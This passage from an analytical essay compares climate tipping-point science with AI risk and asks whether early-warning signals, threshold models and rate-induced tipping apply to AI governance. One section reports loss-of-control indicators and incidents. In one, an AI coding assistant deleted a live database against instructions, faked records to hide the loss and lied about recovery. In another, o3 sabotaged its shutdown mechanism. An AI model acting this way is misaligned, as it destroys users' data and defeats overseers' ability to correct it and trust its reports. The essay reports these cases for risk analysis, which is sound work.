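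Rivals have accepted limits before, with mixed results. The Global Call cites the Cold War treaties on nuclear and biological weapons. The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining it. The later treaty on chemical weapons does have inspectors, who have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. Verification seems to explain much of the difference. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can limit the development of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This is more plausible for training runs, which need enormous data centres, than for finished models, which anyone can copy onto a few disks.

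Without an agreement, a red line that only the leaders respect delays its crossing by about the length of their lead, which is roughly four to eight months over the best open models. The delay could be shorter if the followers had spare computing power, or longer if they had been relying on the leaders' work. Either way, it would probably be too short for a response that takes 12 months.

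## Early-warning signs and objections to the tipping-point frame

Climate scientists have a statistical method for detecting that a system is losing stability, even when they don't know where its threshold is. The same method would help people set red lines for AI if it worked there, but it probably won't work for the fastest dangers. It can also raise false alarms in climate research, and some climate scientists would rather not talk about "tipping points" at all.

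### Slower recovery near a threshold

Near certain kinds of threshold, a system recovers more slowly from disturbances, which researchers call critical slowing down. The forces that restore the system weaken, so the effects of each disturbance last longer and add to those of earlier ones. The fluctuations grow, and each measurement becomes more similar to the one before.

Suppose that a forest regrows half of any lost tree cover within a year. Half of the damage from a fire remains after one year, a quarter after two, and less than a tenth after four. If the climate becomes drier and the forest regrows only a tenth of the remaining loss each year, the same damage takes 22 years to fall below a tenth. The last column of the table assumes that random shocks of the same typical size hit the forest every year.

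| Damage left after one year | Years until less than a tenth is left | Typical fluctuation, compared with one year's shock |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 1.2 times as large |
| 90% | 22 | 2.3 times as large |
| 98% | 114 | 5 times as large |

These signs can appear while average tree cover is still normal. The first column also equals the correlation between one year's tree cover and the next, so scientists can estimate it from a long record without waiting for a large fire.

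The equation behind the rule for safe overshoots, τx′ = x² + r, behaves the same way. While the pressure r is below zero, a small push away from the stable state shrinks at a rate of 2√(−r)/τ. The push falls to about a third of its size in 0.5τ when r is −1, but in 5τ when r is −0.01. At the threshold, the rate is zero and the system no longer recovers.

Slow systems therefore give little information, which is why Kopp and colleagues require fluctuations that are fast compared with the shift. If τ is 100 years, one recovery near the threshold takes about 500 years, and satellites have monitored the ice sheets for only 34 years. A system that recovered in a week and took two years to reach its threshold would provide about a hundred recoveries to compare.

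### The record in climate data

In 2021, Niklas Boers and Martin Rypdal concluded from signs of critical slowing down that the western Greenland ice sheet was close to a tipping point. The political scientist Manjana Milkoreit cites their result in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Governing the unthinkable*. Other researchers have found similar signs in reconstructions of past climates, instrument records and satellite data.

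Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, explain why such results are hard to interpret. They ran a simple model of the Atlantic circulation twice, gradually adding fresh water in each run. The circulation reached a tipping point when the salt feedback was strong, but changed smoothly and reversibly when it was weak. All three standard measures of slowing gave a statistically significant warning in both runs. The signs can therefore show that a system is becoming less stable, but not that it is about to tip.

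Researchers on both sides, including Boers and colleagues, accept that false alarms can occur when a system's stable state moves in proportion to the pressure on it. Rietkerk withdrew a criticism of Boers and colleagues in *Correction to: Warning for climate tipping without compromising credibility* (Rietkerk, Haasnoot and van Vuuren, 2026).

Changes in measurement can also look like warnings. One record of ocean salinity fills its gaps with the average for 1971 to 2000. The earlier data have more gaps, so the record fluctuates more over time, a supposed sign of tipping, even if the ocean hasn't changed. Averaging a growing number of records reduces the fluctuations over time but makes successive values more alike, which is another supposed sign.

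False alarms matter more when few systems are in danger. Suppose scientists monitor 20 systems, four of which are approaching a threshold. If the signs appear in three of those four and in four of the other 16, only three of the seven warnings are correct. Even a correct warning doesn't show when the system will cross the threshold, because the signs don't measure how close it is.

### Looking for similar signs in AI

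Applying the method to AI requires identifying what is stable, what disturbs it, and what counts as recovery. This is easiest for gradual dependence. A tax office could switch off its AI for one day a year and measure how long the staff take to clear the backlog. If they need two days one year, four the next and nine the year after, the office is losing its ability to manage without AI. The test satisfies the condition from Kopp and colleagues, since the backlog lasts days and the dependence grows over years. Slower recovery wouldn't prove that a threshold existed, but it would give managers a reason to train more staff either way.

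Early-warning signs are much less promising for a sudden takeover. Developers replace their models every few months, so a series of measurements may compare different systems instead of following one system as it becomes less stable. A hostile model might also conceal its aims until it could win.

Counts of AI incidents have some of the same problems as the salinity record. OpenAI began publishing more incidents after it set up a new reporting process in September 2026, so a rise in the published total could reflect better reporting, worse behaviour or both. Greater use can also raise the total. If one session in a million goes wrong, ten times as many sessions produce ten times as many incidents, even though the model is no worse.

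*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, instead borrows a method from military intelligence. During the Cold War, American analysts listed in advance what an enemy would probably do before an attack, such as massing equipment, and then watched for those signs. The report proposes seven such indicators for AI.

| Indicator | What an AI system would be doing |
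|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement |
| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or human help beyond its limits |
| Goal misgeneralization | Competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but isn't what people wanted |
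| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less safe or truthful in use |

They found documented examples of all seven. In 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records, which hid the loss, and falsely told its user that the data could not be restored. In experiments by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions made such sabotage less common, but some models still did it.

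The report also proposes a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the indicators appear only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, at least three indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, attempts to regain control no longer work. The scale also has a line beyond which people can't restore a system to a safe state "without destructive measures". This is close to a point of no return, except that people might still be willing to use destructive measures.

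Real incidents are hard to place on this scale. The deleted database was an isolated case, which suggests Level 2, but it also involved concealment, measurable harm and signs of at least three indicators, which suggests Level 4. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test but harmed a real company, so it is hard to classify as either research or real use. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't take a position on the current level. They also warn that a loss of control could develop in ways nobody has foreseen, that a system at Level 4 may already be in wide use, and that AI may act too fast for people to contain it.

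The list is still a sensible guide for investigators. It can help them notice a dangerous tendency, but, as with critical slowing down, they can't use it to determine how much time remains. They also need to be able to observe what AI systems do, and in December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor.

### A threshold model of AI catastrophe

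*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies a threshold model to AI. A single number describes the state of an AI system, such as how misaligned it is, and a control parameter varies at random. While the parameter is below a critical value, the system is safe and causes no loss. Once the parameter exceeds that value, the system jumps to a dangerous state and the loss may be enormous. Perrier argues that the chance of an extreme loss is then practically the same as the chance of crossing the critical value. If that were right, regulators could control the risk of catastrophe by keeping that one parameter below its critical value.

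Perrier assumes that such a threshold exists, that one number can describe the system, and that there is no loss below the threshold, but offers no data for these assumptions. Perrier also leaves open what α measures, which might be computing power, how independently the system acts, or the strength of attacks on it. By contrast, modellers of the Greenland ice sheet know to measure ice and temperature, and can compare their results with geological evidence.

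The mathematics has a problem too. Perrier's working example is an energy landscape of the form

V = x³ − αx

with its critical value at zero. When α is above zero, the stable state is at x = √(α/3). Just past the threshold, this is still close to zero, so nothing jumps. If the loss is x², it equals α/3, which means that a loss of 1 requires α to reach 3 and a loss of 100 requires it to reach 300. The chance of an extreme loss is therefore the chance of going far beyond the threshold, which may be much smaller than the chance of crossing it. Perrier's theorem requires the extra distance to shrink as the loss grows, but the formula that Perrier derives for this distance makes it grow.

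A model with a real jump would avoid this problem for losses up to the size of the jump, but someone would still have to show that AI systems jump this way.

Perrier's approach comes from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that became popular in the 1970s. Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *To tip or not to tip*, describe how researchers applied it to biology, economics, psychology and linguistics. Critics soon objected that these applications had little justification and predicted little, and the theory fell out of favour. Börner and Dijkstra fear that tipping theory could also fall out of favour if researchers use it loosely. A model of AI catastrophe whose control parameter is unidentified is open to the same objection.

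### When the speed of change does the damage

A system can tip without crossing any critical level if conditions change too quickly. Ashwin and colleagues described this process, called rate-induced tipping, in 2012. Examples include herbivores whose food supply improves too quickly and the Atlantic circulation in simulations of fast warming.

Börner and Dijkstra use a simple model to show that a system can tip below its threshold if the pressure on it rises too fast. The model's threshold is at a pressure of 1. They raise the pressure steadily from 0 to 0.7 and then hold it there. The system adjusts if the rise takes 200 units of time, but tips if it takes about 143.

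We can picture the stable state as the bottom of a valley, and a change in conditions as a movement of the whole valley. The system follows, but it can move only so fast. Let y be its position relative to the moving valley, μ the fastest movement it can follow, and v the speed of the valley. In the simplest case,

y′ = y² − μ + v

This is the earlier equation with v − μ in place of the pressure r and τ set to 1. If v is below μ, the system trails the valley but keeps up with it. If v is above μ, the system has no stable position, so it falls further behind until it crosses the ridge at the valley's edge. The equation doesn't include the distance the valley has moved.

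Suppose μ is 1 unit a year and the valley has to move 10 units. If it moves over 20 years, v is 0.5 and the system keeps up. If it moves over five years, v is 2, and the system crosses the ridge after about 19 months. By then the valley has moved only about 3 of the 10 units, but stopping it would no longer help.

This seems to describe many worries about AI better than a fixed threshold does. Institutions might cope with a given level of AI capability if it arrived over 20 years but fail if it arrived in two. Amodei's proposal to slow AI progress, Russell's comparison between the time left and the time people need, and Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in slow adoption are all about speed. A limit on speed would resemble the German council's limit on the rate of warming.

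But rate-induced tipping needs a feedback that carries the system further from its original state even after the change slows down. If laws are two years behind AI and catch up once progress slows, nothing has tipped. Gradual loss of human control might have such a feedback, because people who have lost skills and political influence may be unable to rebuild them when AI stops improving. In cybersecurity, the evidence so far looks more like an ordinary delay, since organizations that have fallen behind can still install patches.

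Slow development can also be dangerous. If nobody knows how to align a superhuman system, building one slowly is safer only if people use the extra time to learn how. Someone who expects any such system to take over would want a limit on capability even if development were slow.

Rietkerk and colleagues say that critical slowing down can't provide advance warning of rate-induced tipping. People would instead have to compare the speed of AI progress with the speed of their own responses. METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic is a start on measuring AI progress. Governments could measure their response speed by timing how long they take to respond to incidents and bring safety rules into force.

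### The case against the frame

In 2025, Kopp and colleagues objected more generally to the tipping-point frame, arguing that the word "point" implies a precision that scientists often don't have, as with the threshold of the Atlantic circulation. The confusion over 1.5 °C is one result. Zack Davis makes a similar objection to dating the loss of human influence over AI.

Critics also object that the frame groups very different processes together. More than 2,200 papers now use it, on subjects including ocean currents, social cohesion, clean energy prices and food waste. Even the climate examples differ. Ice sheet loss sustains itself but isn't abrupt on a human timescale. Arctic summer sea ice shrinks roughly in proportion to warming, so its loss seems neither self-amplifying nor irreversible. The AI cases differ just as much. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible even without feedback.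 An intelligence explosion depends on feedback but might be reversible for some time.

The frame can also hide disagreements about which changes are good. In 2023, the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, warned that pressure against fossil fuels "may reach a tipping point with irreversible consequences", an outcome many climate campaigners would have welcomed.

Finally, Kopp and colleagues doubt that talk of tipping points leads people to act. In a survey of the British public, people were less aware of tipping points than of climate change in general, and more doubtful that society could respond effectively to them. In an experiment, people given information about tipping points were no more or less likely to think climate change was controllable than people given information about gradual change. The evidence is thin, as Kopp and colleagues acknowledge, and the experiment gives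 no sign that the frame does harm.

They think policy is more likely to change after a visible crisis. The news site Grist gives the example of New York, which spent heavily on climate adaptation after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Kopp told Grist that nobody will ever announce, "Today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing." AI can cause visible crises, though people might not survive the first serious one.

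Kopp and colleagues suggest a useful test for basing policy on a tipping point: specify what people would do if, and only if, they knew a system was about to cross it. For most climate elements, they find little to do beyond cutting emissions faster, which people should do anyway, and emergency measures such as reflecting sunlight. The test is easier to meet for AI. A company that knew its next training run would produce an uncontrollable system could cancel the run, which it might have no other reason to do. Knowing where a threshold lies would therefore be more valuable for AI than for much of the climate, though the AI threshold may be even harder to find.

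They propose instead that researchers specify separately whether a change is abrupt, irreversible or self-amplifying. They would also call poorly understood dangers "potential surprises" and avoid treating an unknown likelihood as a low one. This second proposal would suit AI takeover, since there are no past cases from which to calculate the odds.

### The defence

Timothy Lenton told Grist that tipping points "are real and are well established in both climate and social systems". He said that the critics had misrepresented efforts to clarify the term, and that in his experience it helps people understand the risks. Kopp and colleagues accept that large, self-sustaining changes can happen, so Lenton's claim that tipping points are real does little to settle the disagreement. The term may help people understand the risks, but one scientist's experience is no better as evidence than the surveys.

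Lenton and Milkoreit also co-wrote *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* with Abrams, Pereira and colleagues. As its title suggests, they still want to connect tipping in different kinds of system, but Kopp and colleagues think researchers should stop trying to do this.

Börner and Dijkstra agree that people use the term "tipping point" loosely, but would fix this by defining a tipping event instead of a point. On their definition, a system tips if it changes out of proportion to whatever is driving it, a self-amplifying feedback causes the change, and the new state lasts at least as long as the transition took. The change need not be abrupt or irreversible.

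They test for this by fitting a simple linear model to the system's behaviour and checking whether the model stops working, so the result can depend on which model they choose. In one set of Atlantic simulations, a model that allowed for centuries-long oscillations correctly separated the runs that tipped from those that didn't, but one with shorter oscillations failed. The test also works only in hindsight. If AI took ten years to displace human decision-making, researchers would have to wait another ten to confirm that society had tipped. The definition could discourage people from calling every rapid change a tipping point, but it can't help anyone decide whether to intervene.

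Milkoreit's defence of the tipping-point frame in the Global Challenges Foundation essay depends less on prediction. She argues that ordinary climate policy assumes gradual, predictable and reversible change, while tipping processes are "moments of commitment to irrevocable systemic shifts". Governments make decisions within election cycles, but the results unfold over decades, centuries or millennia. She wants institutions that can detect early warnings, "act before certainty" and represent the people who will live with the results. Her suggestions include citizens' assemblies and representation for future generations in parliaments and courts.

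The overshoot simulations for Greenland suggest that "irrevocable" is too strong, and a government that took the word literally might give up too early. But Milkoreit is right that the most important decisions may come long before the harm, and that waiting for certainty can mean waiting too long. Both points apply to AI because neither requires a precise threshold or a reliable warning signal.

Her proposed institutions are harder to transfer to AI. They are meant to protect people who haven't been born, whereas much of the harm from AI could fall on the people now making the decisions. A citizens' assembly that takes a year to decide would be quick enough for an ice sheet, but AI companies might release several new models in that time.
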